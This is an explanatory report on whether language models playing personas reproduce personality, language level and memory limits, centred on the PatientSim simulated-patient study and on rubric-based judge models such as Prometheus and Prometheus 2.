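# Whether language models in role-play reproduce a persona's personality, language level and memory limits, and how fidelity is scored

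## What persona role-play is and what it means to be faithful to a persona

Persona role-play means giving a language model a description of a person, called the persona, and having it talk as that person would. The persona can be one line about someone's occupation, or several pages of biography, temperament and speech habits. Companies use role-play to build game characters and companions, and researchers use it to train doctors and to test other AI systems. Persona fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches the description.

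In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built simulated patients (models that play a patient in conversation with a human or model doctor) from traits such as overanxiety, basic English and poor memory of their own medical history. A model might play a woman with all three traits who comes to an emergency department with chest pain. If the doctor asks about a history of hypertension, a faithful model has her miss the word and say that she doesn't understand. When the doctor tries "high blood pressure", she might say that a doctor told her something before but she forgets what, then ask whether it is her heart and whether she is dying. She might remember taking a white pill in the morning but not its name, and a few minutes later worry about a stroke instead.

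The model playing this patient has her record in its prompt, including drug names, and can define hypertension, so much of playing her consists of leaving out what it knows. Anxiety requires adding detail, which can conflict with her limited English. Kyung and colleagues instruct the model to give detailed, dramatic accounts of minor discomforts when the patient is overanxious, but to use short phrases and simple words when her English is basic. Whoever scores the conversation has to decide how an overanxious patient with a very small vocabulary would sound.

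### From base model to simulated patient

A language model starts out as a base model, which developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The model is a probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) over the next token, given all the tokens so far. To generate text, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. People wrote most of the training text and appear throughout it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model cannot predict such text well without modelling the people in it. In one of their examples, a man in a story must recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself, and continuing the story sensibly requires some representation of what he wants. They use "persona" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way. Here the word refers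 more narrowly to a written description.

Instruction tuning comes after this first phase. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as further training of the pre-trained model on examples formatted in natural language. Developers usually add training that reinforces helpful and accurate answers and discourages harmful ones. The resulting instruction-tuned model is the kind behind ordinary chatbots. Marks and colleagues describe the assistant that users talk to as itself a character, refined by the later training, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a model playing our patient has to switch from the well-informed, clear and eager-to-help character it has been trained extensively to play to one that is close to the opposite.

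Developers usually assign a persona in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains why this works. If the text opens by describing a character, the most plausible continuation is something that character would say. The paper's explanation is about base models, but it also applies to chat models.

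They also compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a model that agrees to "think of an object" does not settle on one. If the player has it regenerate its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Similarly, if a simulated patient's description leaves out her sister, there is no fact about a sister until the doctor asks and the model makes one up. The growing conversation can also extend or overwrite the original description, which is one cause of persona drift, the fading or changing of a persona's traits over time.

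The model fills gaps in a persona's description with different material depending on the kind of persona. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Persona to Personalization*, sort personas into demographic ones (a type of person, such as a mathematician or an extrovert), character ones (Socrates, Hermione Granger) and individualized ones, which developers build from a particular user's data. Our patient is mostly a demographic persona with a medical record attached. The model has no novels about her to draw on, so where her description runs out, it has to rely on what it has learned about anxious people, or people with little English, in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this type of role-play relies on statistical stereotypes.

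Developers can also train a model for a role, for instance on a character's dialogues, but this report focuses on models without such training. Kyung and colleagues ask whether language models "naturally" reflect persona traits, meaning from a prompt alone. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) calls this approach training-free. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes prompting an instruction-tuned model as the dominant way to simulate users, but argues that base models would simulate them better.

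A model can express a trait "naturally" even when a long prompt asks for it. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) observe in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* that a one-line instruction to be a British nobleman produces the manner of speech but does little to keep personality and behaviour stable over many turns. PatientSim's prompt is much longer and spells out behaviours, such as repeatedly asking for confirmation that nothing is seriously wrong. A model that complies has shown that it can follow detailed instructions, but not that it can do the harder task of working out how such a patient behaves from the word "overanxious" alone.

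Fidelity depends a great deal on the prompt. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic meetings, removed persona information from the system prompts of models without role-specific training. Their fidelity scores fell sharply, and the models often produced generic replies or summaries instead of speaking in character.

### The traits and the scales for them

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five model. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, traces the model to two traditions. One studies the words that different languages have for describing people. The other applies factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the few dimensions underlying many answers, to personality questionnaires. The definitions below follow *Personality traits and motivational patterns of social media use*.

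| Trait | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociable, active, assertive, inclined to positive emotion |
| Agreeableness | Seeks harmony and cooperation with others |
| Conscientiousness | Self-disciplined, goal-directed, plans ahead, keeps to rules |
| Neuroticism | Prone to anxiety, sadness and emotional instability |
| Openness to experience | Creative, original |

Our patient would score high on neuroticism. But Kyung and colleagues judged the Big Five traits too broad for their purpose, since they influence a consultation only indirectly, and instead used six conversational styles: impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose and neutral. A researcher can check the Big Five by having the persona fill in a standard questionnaire and comparing its answers with the description, but a style like "distrustful" has no standard questionnaire, so somebody has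 to read the conversation and judge whether it fits.

The usual scale for language level is the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR). Studies often merge its six levels (A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2) into A (basic), B (intermediate) and C (advanced or proficient). The scale covers understanding as well as speaking, so a persona at level A should fail to follow a complicated question. A model that answers such a question correctly in broken English reproduces the persona's speech but not its limited understanding.

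Health literacy differs from language level. The official US definition, given in the CDC's *What Is Health Literacy?*, is a person's ability to find, understand and use information and services when making decisions about health. This wording dates from August 2020 and puts more emphasis than the earlier one on using information as well as understanding it. A fluent lawyer can have low health literacy, and a cardiologist newly arrived in the country can have high health literacy and poor English. PatientSim does not allow for either of them, because its instructions for level C include expert-level medical knowledge and those for level A include limited medical knowledge. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) sets health literacy (low or high) separately from education (elementary school, high school or college), so evaluators can see which of the two a model gets wrong.

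Recall level is how well the persona should remember its own history. Kyung and colleagues use two levels. At the low level, the patient often forgets past diagnoses, operations, family illnesses and even current medication. Jang and colleagues use three levels (poor, partial and accurate), and their setting also determines whether a patient who can't remember something offers an approximation or admits to being unsure.

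### Fidelity, factual accuracy and realism

Fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches the persona's description. Factual accuracy is how closely the persona's statements about itself match its biography, which for a simulated patient is the medical record. Realism is how closely the behaviour resembles that of real people of the kind described. Studies often don't separate the three. Chen and colleagues, for example, include knowledge in their definition of persona fidelity, along with linguistic habits, personality, beliefs and decisions, so a character who gets a biographical detail wrong also loses fidelity. This makes sense for Hermione Granger, but not for a patient with poor recall, who should get some of her biography wrong. If she recites her medications with the correct doses, her answer is accurate but doesn't fit the persona.

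*VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI on patients who communicate badly, warns of the opposite failure, in which a PatientSim patient told to have memory loss might invent a timeline that contradicts the record. The example is hypothetical, and real patients with bad memories do misreport their histories, so a wrong date need not count against fidelity. But invented symptoms or dates make it harder to test a diagnostic system, because the diagnosis in the record may no longer be the right conclusion from the conversation. A wrong answer could then come from the patient's errors or the system's. Kyung and colleagues, who built PatientSim, avoid this problem by measuring factual accuracy only on patients with a neutral personality, intermediate English, good recall and no confusion. This keeps those traits from affecting the accuracy scores, but it doesn't show how accurate the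 forgetful patients are.

Fidelity to a persona is also different from realism. A simulated patient who asks in every reply whether she is dying fits the word "overanxious" about as well as anyone could, but few doctors will have met a patient like her. A vague, slightly bored patient may be realistic but not match that persona at all. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a simulator of people who use AI agents, annotators rated role adherence and human-like imperfection on separate scales, and also guessed whether each transcript came from a real user.

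Realism can also mean either that a simulation matches an expert's expectations or that a set of simulated dialogues resembles a set of real ones. Kyung and colleagues tested the first by asking clinicians whether the patient's way of communicating matched what they would expect of a real emergency patient. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sets of dialogues, because each simulated dialogue can look plausible by itself even when the set does not resemble the real one. For example, one talkative, well-organised patient would not be odd, but a hundred in a row would be.

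### Why researchers simulate people

Medical schools have long hired standardized patients, actors who learn a case and present it to students. These actors are expensive and not always available, while a language model is inexpensive and always available. *PatientHub* (2026), a framework that brings existing patient simulators together, lists three uses for them: training clinicians, testing AI systems without risk to real people, and producing synthetic data. It also says that judge models, language models that grade another model's output, have become the practical way to evaluate this work. *EmoPatient* (2026) cites some evidence that the training works, from prospective and randomized studies that report measurable benefits for clinical decision-making. Jae Ho Sohn, one of the researchers behind PatientSim, says in UCSF's *AI-Generated Patient Interactions for Medical Training* that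 the simulator should serve future AI systems as well as doctors in training.

For all these uses, a simulated patient who volunteers a complete and orderly history is a problem. Students, for example, don't get to practise taking a history, and Kyung and colleagues cite research that about 80% of diagnoses rest on history-taking alone. Simulated students present a similar problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored them described systematic failures of authenticity.

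How realistically a model plays a user affects tests of AI systems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that customer-service agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start, stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes and never became properly frustrated. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that success rates differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user, so a result from a single simulator partly reflects the choice of simulator.

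DischargeBench, whose results depend heavily on its personas, tests whether language models can explain a discharge plan to patients who are leaving hospital. It uses 320 simulated patients with set personalities, education, health literacy and recall. Distrustful and anxious patients understood less with all eight models tested, so a benchmark with only calm, trusting patients would have overstated every model's performance. The comprehension score also comes from the simulated patient, who answers six questions about the plan after the conversation. Jang and colleagues call the score a proxy, not a measure of real learning. They remove the clinical details from the patient's prompt before the questions begin so that the patient cannot simply read off the answers, but the underlying model still has its general medical knowledge. If a patient with low health literacy uses that knowledge to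 make sense of a poor explanation, the score will overstate how well the tested model explained the plan.

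## How a persona is written into a prompt and tested in conversation

A developer can write a persona, such as an anxious patient, into a prompt in at least five ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave the model to fill in.

| Way of specifying her | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Famous name | "You are Mrs Bennet from *Pride and Prejudice*" | Everything, from what it has read about her |
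| Biography | A page on her life, family and worries | How such a person would talk to a doctor |
| Trait label | "You are overanxious" | What overanxious people do |
| Scale value | "Neuroticism: 4.6 out of 5" | What the trait is, and how 4.6 differs from 3.5 |
| List of behaviours | "Keep asking whether it is serious" | The wording and the timing |

### From a famous name to a list of behaviours

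A famous name is the shortest prompt, and it can draw on a great deal of information because the model was trained on the novel and on what people wrote about it. This complicates testing, since a model that plays Draco Malfoy well may be relying on its training data about him instead of the description in the prompt, which won't help it play our patient. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the character names in the prompts with a placeholder and put the names back into the replies before scoring them. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on two benchmarks of fictional characters.

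Removing the names lowered performance overall, but not by much and not for every model. On RoleAgentBench, where a judge model compares two replies, replies from prompts with names won more often. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, uses a trained scoring model to rate replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79, which was statistically significant. Gemini's fell from 3.33 to 3.23, which was not, and Llama's stayed at 2.91. The effect of a name could be larger than these results show, since other clues remained in the prompts. In one example, the nameless Malfoy still talks about Potter, Longbottom and a Remembrall, and a model with those words in its training data can probably identify the character from them.

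Peng and Chen then added the character's Myers-Briggs type to the nameless prompts, with an explanation of the categories. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is a popular questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen personality types. The types came from votes on a fan website, from the model's answers to the questionnaire in character, or from an interview with the model in character. All three sources helped about equally. On RoleAgentBench, replies to prompts with personality information won more often than they lost. Two psychology students who knew the Harry Potter books also preferred these replies, although their agreement with each other was only fair to moderate.

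Peng and Chen call the improvement consistent, which seems a little strong for CharacterEval. GPT-4o's score for consistency with the character rose from 2.80 to between 2.88 and 2.98, but Gemini's rose by less than 0.04 and Llama's fell by about 0.01. Replacing the types with Big Five scores produced no significant gains on that benchmark, where only nine characters had such scores. GPT-4o's self-generated types added no new facts about the character, since it had inferred them from a description already in its prompt. It still improved, so the model presumably benefits from having a trait stated outright even when it can infer it.

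How much a character's name matters probably depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of about 550 to 620 words for 109 well-known characters and 102 newly invented ones, and had five open models play them. In single-question interviews, the known characters scored at most 0.07 points higher, on averages of about 4.5. In longer scenes, the invented characters scored slightly higher, but the difference was significant for only one model. Rewriting the biography's labelled fields as continuous prose also made little difference, whereas making a character immoral lowered the scores a lot. Jun and colleagues limit the findings on names and format to detailed biographies like theirs. Our patient comes with a detailed medical record, so it may not matter much that she isn't a well-known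 character.

Trait labels are much shorter. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a study of self-reports and behaviour, uses typical wordings from earlier research, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." A label like this gives no degree of strength, so researchers who want a population of varied people use graded words ("fairly", "very") or numbers. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tried both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played 471 people and filled in questionnaires as each of them. The measured traits were closer to the assigned ones when the prompt gave numbers. For personas taken from real participants, the typical error was 0.53 with numbers and 0.61 with words; for synthetic personas, it was 0.56 and 0.63. This advantage may not carry over to conversation, because questionnaire answers are also numbers, and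 a model that reads "4 out of 5" can tick mostly fours without working out how such a person would talk.

*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that label a persona's traits with prompts that specify its behaviour. Each of eight customer personas was written in both versions. For the "Anxious Inquirer", the "what you are" version gives adjectives such as "hesitant" and "apologetic", her motives and a few example phrases. The "what to do" version sets how often she hedges, asks questions or uses polite phrases, on a scale from none to high, and adds rules against sounding like an assistant. Ten models played the personas in conversations with customer-service agents.

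The results were scored on two measures, both based on counting, without a judge model. The first is how well software can distinguish the personas using short runs of letters, where 0.5 is chance. The second is the rank correlation between how much of a feature each persona should show and how much it does. With GPT-5-mini, describing personas by behaviours instead of adjectives raised the first measure from 0.45 to 0.64 and the second from 0.15 to 0.57. Behaviours did better with six of the ten models, but had almost no effect on the Gemini models or on Gemma, Google's open model. Capability was a poor predictor of which models would benefit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more than the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 on both measures.

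The rank correlation is biased towards the behavioural version because it counts features, such as how often to hedge, that this version specifies and the adjectives don't. The software that tells personas apart doesn't have this bias, so the advantage looks real. Part of the advantage comes from the rules against sounding like an assistant. When Konnelly and colleagues removed them from GPT-5-mini's prompt, the rank correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 that adjectives achieved on the same comparison. They also found that following the instructions did not make the customers sound natural, with some models starting sentence after sentence with "um".

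More specific prompts are not always better either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares four kinds of persona, from demographics alone to priming with the scenario, and finds none that is best on every measure. In one test, personas primed with general attitudes to security and privacy gave false information almost every time, whether or not they saw a link to a privacy policy. Personas primed with the scenario gave false information 100 times out of 100 without the link and 21 times with it, close to the published result. But on another set of questions, the scenario-primed personas chose the top answer 754 times out of 759. The other personas' answers varied more, and some mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

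### How PatientSim builds a patient

PatientSim combines a biography with a list of behaviours. The biographies come from the MIMIC databases, which hold de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. Kyung and colleagues selected emergency visits with a single diagnosis, which had to be one of five conditions that a doctor can reasonably tell apart by talking to the patient: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke. They excluded patients whose records mention an altered mental state or slurred speech, because these could interfere with describing symptoms or with the assigned language level.

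Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted details from the discharge notes and made up plausible ones where the notes didn't mention a patient's job, exercise or living situation. This produced 170 profiles with 24 items each, including allergies, family illnesses, current medication, pain score and the symptoms the patient has or denies having. The profile also contains the diagnosis, but the patient wouldn't know it, so the prompt includes an instruction not to reveal it.

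PatientSim defines each persona by personality (six types), language level (three), recall level (two) and mental state (normal or highly confused). It uses 37 of the 72 possible combinations: all 36 with a normal mental state, and one highly confused patient with a neutral personality, intermediate English and good recall.

This is because severe confusion hides the other traits. A highly confused patient misunderstands questions, can't recall events and may become frightened or aggressive, and an observer can't tell whether this comes from confusion, poor English, poor memory or an anxious personality. Two doctors who talked to confused patients with every combination of the other traits came to the same conclusion. When Kyung and colleagues switched some normal patients to highly confused and changed nothing else, the judge model's scores for the other three traits fell by 0.25 to 0.35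 points. Leaving out these combinations makes sense for scoring, but it excludes patients whom emergency departments surely see, such as a confused patient who speaks little English.

The prompt begins with an instruction to imagine being a patient in an emergency department. It then gives the patient's background, the details of the visit, a description for each of the four axes and thirteen general guidelines. For our patient, who is overanxious, has basic English and forgets her history, the personality description includes moving from one imagined illness to another. The language description has an instruction to answer difficult questions with "What?" or "I don't understand", and lists sample words she knows and doesn't know. The recall description is two lines about what she forgets.

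A reminder at the end of the prompt briefly restates each trait. This patient is described there as "excessively worried and tends to exaggerate symptoms". But the general guidelines are to avoid mechanical repetition and an exaggerated tone, so the model has to balance the two. Kyung and colleagues revised the prompt several times, using evaluations by a language model, their own reading and two rounds of comments from medical experts. A developer's first attempt at a similar patient would probably work less well.

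The prompt also limits each reply to three sentences of at most 20 words, except that verbose patients get eight sentences. This limit does part of the acting. When Llama 3.3 70B played the patients, the verbose ones averaged 8.2 sentences per reply and the other personalities about three, so a model could look verbose simply by using its full allowance. (The verbose patients' sentences also averaged nearly 28 words, well over the limit.)

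### The conversations and their scores

GPT-4o mini plays the doctor. It is given the patient's age, gender and means of arrival, and can ask up to 30 questions before listing the most likely diagnoses, though it usually finishes within about 15 turns. Kyung and colleagues chose it because it obtained more information from the patients than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B did, after weighting for consistency with the profile. Its prompt instructs it to be kind and patient, ask one question at a time, offer reassurance and adapt to the patient's level of understanding. This may make the test easier, because the doctor gives an impatient patient little reason to be irritated and may use few words that a patient with basic English should not understand.

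Eight models played the patient. The dataset that Kyung and colleagues released sets aside 108 of its 170 profiles for testing persona fidelity, 52 for factual accuracy and plausibility, and 10 for checking the software that classifies sentences. They assigned the 37 personas at random to the 108 profiles, so each model played each persona about three times on average, though the highly confused one appeared more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave scores from 1 to 4 for personality, language, recall, confusion and realism. The table shows the average of these five scores and the share of statements on topics covered by the profile that agreed with it. A number with a B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

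| Model playing the patient | Average persona score (out of 4) | Statements that agreed with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.68 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.60 | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.46 | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.34 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 3.31 | 96.8% |

All the averages are high, and only 0.37 points separate the best model from the worst. Kyung and colleagues point out that the 8B Llama did better than the 72B Qwen, and conclude that better general benchmark performance doesn't always mean higher fidelity in simulation.

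The exact ranking is fragile, though. The judge scored confusion only for the highly confused patients, apparently in just eight conversations per model (every confusion score is a multiple of one eighth), yet confusion makes up a fifth of the average. Without it, the 72B Qwen moves slightly ahead of the 8B Llama, at 3.46 to 3.43. Gemini 2.5 Flash narrowly passes Llama 3.3 to take first place, though Gemini is also the judge, and the DeepSeek model rises from last to fourth. Kyung and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so we don't know how much the scores would change on a second run. The more general point about size holds up better, since an 8B model still comes within 0.03 points of a 72B one without the confusion scores.

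Factual accuracy rose with model size. Llama 3.3's statements agreed with the profile 98.1% of the time, and the open models with at least 70 billion parameters all did better than the two small ones. Kyung and colleagues suggest that small models have more trouble with long contexts. Persona fidelity did not rise with size, so a model that gets a patient's history right may still play the patient's personality badly.

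Because Llama 3.3 did well on both, they chose it for a test with four general practitioners, who each talked to 27 simulated patients for about 10 to 15 minutes each. The doctors rated these 108 conversations 3.89 out of 4 on average and marked only five as disappointing, four of which involved patients with low language proficiency. The 3.89 is not directly comparable with the judge model's 3.68 because it includes a sixth criterion, whether the simulator would be useful for teaching, and because the doctors asked their own questions instead of reading GPT-4o mini's conversations.

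The doctors had also seen the persona's description before they rated the model's portrayal. Someone who knows that a patient is meant to be distrustful will look for distrust and probably find it. Asking the doctors to guess the persona from the conversation first would have been a harder and more informative test of the model.

### What a model can do without instructions

PatientSim's prompt specifies how each persona should behave, so its scores can't show whether models reflect traits "naturally". For example, a model playing the distrustful patient is instructed to doubt the doctor's knowledge, question the doctor's intentions, refuse questions that seem unnecessary and cite friends or online sources. The judge model also receives the persona's description, so a high score mostly means that the model playing the patient followed its instructions.

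PatientSim doesn't run the same patients with only the word "distrustful" in the prompt, so it can't show what the model can work out for itself. The nearest evidence is from Konnelly and colleagues' adjective version. For most models, the software could barely tell the personas in that version apart, if at all. But those personas were customers rather than patients, the measure covers only style, and even that version included example phrases.

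This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as giving students practice with an anxious patient. The teacher knows how such a patient behaves and can write it down, so a model that follows the description is good enough. It matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to learn how anxious patients would react to a new consent form, because if the prompt already lists their reactions, the simulation can only repeat them.

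The prompts also differ in how much they leave for the model to determine. The distrustful patient's prompt gives four fairly concrete instructions but doesn't specify which questions count as unnecessary. The low-recall patient's prompt covers what she forgets but leaves the model to determine whether she guesses, apologises or mixes up two operations. Her recall score therefore depends more on what the model has learned about forgetful people.

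## How a judge model scores fidelity with a rubric

In PatientSim, a judge model scores each conversation using a rubric, a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. Kyung and colleagues adapted the judge's prompt from one that Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prometheus*, which presents an open language model that only grades other models' answers.

In 2023, researchers who used a language model as a grader mostly used GPT-4. Kim and colleagues objected that grading four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000, and that OpenAI could change the model at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce. They also wanted a judge that could apply a user's own criterion, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to the boss. Most evaluations at the time asked only which answer was better in general. That standard is not much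 use for our patient, whose best answer to a question about her medication may be that she doesn't know.

### The parts of a rubric prompt

A Prometheus prompt has four inputs: a user's instruction to a model, the model's response, a rubric and a reference answer. The rubric consists of a question, such as whether a non-expert could understand the response, and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. The reference answer is an example that would earn a 5.

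The judge model writes feedback and then gives a score, so the score can depend on the reasons in the feedback. If the model gave the score first, the feedback could only justify a score it had already chosen.

Kim and colleagues argue that grading without a rubric or a reference answer is really several tasks. The judge has to decide which qualities matter, work out what a good answer would be, and only then assess the response. The rubric settles which qualities matter, and the reference answer saves the judge from solving the problem itself. In one of their examples, the task is to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student, and the rubric asks whether a non-expert could follow. Prometheus's feedback objects to unexplained terms such as "chloroplasts" and gives a 3, as does GPT-4's. (Prometheus also objects to "oxygen", which most middle school students can presumably manage.)

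### Training data written to order

Kim and colleagues wrote the first 50 rubrics themselves. They then showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, asked it for a new one, had it paraphrase the results, and repeated this for ten rounds until they had 1,000 rubrics. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions suited to each rubric, because a rubric about formality, for example, doesn't help with a maths problem. This produced 20,000 instructions, each with a reference answer.

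Finally, GPT-4 wrote five responses to each instruction, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. The resulting dataset, the Feedback Collection, has 100,000 graded responses, 20,000 per score. The even split keeps the judge from learning to favor any score. GPT-4 also had to make each response about as long as the reference answer, so that the judge wouldn't learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

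GPT-4 wrote each response in this dataset to match a target score, and nobody graded the responses in the usual way afterward. A response with a score of 2 therefore reflects GPT-4's idea of what a 2 looks like. Its flaws may differ from the mistakes models make when they are not writing to a target score.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open chat model, to produce the feedback and score from the four inputs. The main results come from the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters.

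### How well Prometheus graded

The headline result comes from 45 responses, each with its own rubric. Crowd workers scored them, and Kim and colleagues compared these scores with each judge's using the Pearson correlation:

r = cov(x, y) / (σₓ σᵧ)

Here x and y are the two sets of scores, cov is their covariance and σ is the standard deviation of each. The correlation is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Prometheus reached 0.897, GPT-4 0.882 and GPT-3.5 0.392.

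With 45 responses, the 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so Prometheus and GPT-4 were effectively tied. The test left out maths and coding questions, on which Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. Correlation also ignores constant errors. A judge that gave every response one point too many would still have a correlation of 1. This is harmless for ranking models, but not for judging whether a score of 3.68 out of 4 means that a model plays patients well.

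Prometheus did much worse on other material. Its correlation with human scores was 0.449 on FLASK, a benchmark of chatbot responses with 12 broader rubrics (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024, *Prometheus 2*). In the first paper, its correlation with GPT-4's scores fell from 0.86 on test data made in the same way as its training data to about 0.47 on each of three other benchmarks.

To find out what each part of the format contributes, Kim and colleagues trained versions of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, each with one part missing. The table shows how well these versions' scores correlate with GPT-4's, not with human scores. Vicuna Bench is a set of 80 general chat questions.

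| Missing part | Rubrics seen in training | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt the judge's performance most on all three. Removing the rubric made little difference for rubrics seen in training, presumably because GPT-4 had written the instructions to fit the rubrics, so the judge could guess the rubric from the instructions. On Vicuna Bench, removing the rubric was almost as harmful as removing the reference answer. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which measured correlation with human scores instead, found that the criteria mattered more than the reference answer for every judge it tested. Both parts help, but which one helps more seems to depend on the judge and the test.

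The crowd workers also compared the written feedback, and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's in 58.6% of cases. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being too general, and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical. But people can prefer feedback that is wrong. In one published example, a man stands facing a pole shortly after sunrise, and its shadow falls to his right. He must be facing south, but a chatbot answered east. GPT-4's feedback gives the correct direction and scores the answer 3, while Prometheus's incorrectly gives west and scores it 1. The raters found GPT-4's feedback too abstract and chose Prometheus's.

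### Grading one output or choosing between two

Kim, Shin and colleagues trained Prometheus only for direct assessment, which means grading one output on a scale. The main alternative is pairwise ranking, in which the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. Kim, Suk and colleagues built Prometheus 2 to do both, and write the two tasks as functions:

direct assessment: (i, r, a, e) → (v, s), where s is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

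pairwise ranking: (i, rₘ, rₙ, a, e) → (v, s), where s is m or n

The judge model takes the instruction i, one response r or two responses rₘ and rₙ, the reference answer a and the evaluation criterion e, and produces written feedback v and a decision s. In pairwise ranking, e contains only the criterion, since there are no scores to describe.

PatientSim uses direct assessment, while the RoleAgentBench comparisons of prompts with and without character names used pairwise ranking. A pairwise judge can determine which of two simulated patients is more convincingly anxious, but the better one may still be a poor imitation. Pairwise ranking also needs more judgments. Comparing every pair of PatientSim's eight models would take 28 judgments per patient, instead of eight grades.

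But direct assessment can miss small differences. On Auto-J Eval, a set of response pairs with human preferences, GPT-4 picked the response that people preferred 83% of the time when it saw both together. When it graded them separately, the preferred response got the higher score only 54% of the time. Ties probably explain much of the drop, since two similar responses will often get the same score on a five-point scale. PatientSim's scale has only four points, and all the models it tests average above 3, so it must produce many ties too.

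Kim, Suk and colleagues reused the Feedback Collection to train a pairwise judge. Its five responses per instruction make ten possible pairs. The existing scores determine the winner of each pair, so GPT-4 only had to write new feedback comparing the two responses. This produced 200,000 examples.

Training one model on both datasets together worked badly. With Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks was 0.625 after training on direct assessment alone and 0.595 after training on both. They therefore trained two copies of the model separately, one for each task, and merged their parameters. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of every parameter:

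θ = α θ_direct + (1 − α) θ_pairwise

Prometheus 2 uses a variant that randomly drops some of the changes made by training and rescales the rest before averaging. The merged Mixtral model's average correlation was 0.670, and it also agreed with human preferences more often than the jointly trained one (79% against 75%). Merging two copies trained for the same task did not help, so the gain seems to come from combining the two kinds of judgment. Kim, Suk and colleagues say they can't fully explain why merging works.

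On FLASK, Prometheus 2's correlation with human scores was 0.555, compared with 0.449 for its predecessor and 0.679 for GPT-4. The model works only with a five-point scale or a choice between two responses, so using a four-point scale like PatientSim's would require retraining it or using a different judge.

### Judges and rubrics in 2026

Both Prometheus models are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive general-purpose model, could compete with Prometheus 2. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared the two at detecting incorrect answers based on retrieved documents. Prometheus 2 was better on biomedical questions and simplified explanations, while GPT-4o mini was better on financial reports and on questions that require counting or arithmetic.

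Several papers from 2026 simply prompt a recent general-purpose model with a rubric. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses the open model Qwen3.6-27B. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) scores replies with Google's open Gemma 4 31B, then scores the same replies again with Claude Opus 4.8. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) still uses the Prometheus wording, lightly edited, to prompt Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, with a scale from 0 to 4 and no reference answer.

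Specialised judges still exist, and one of them relies heavily on Prometheus's data. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, trained an open judge based on Qwen3-8B on 34,261 examples, of which 22,450 came from the Feedback Collection. RubriX generates no text. It turns the response (with its conversation and criterion) into one vector and each score description into another, and measures how closely they match. If sₖ is 100 times the cosine similarity between the response and the description of score k, the probability of that score is

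pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

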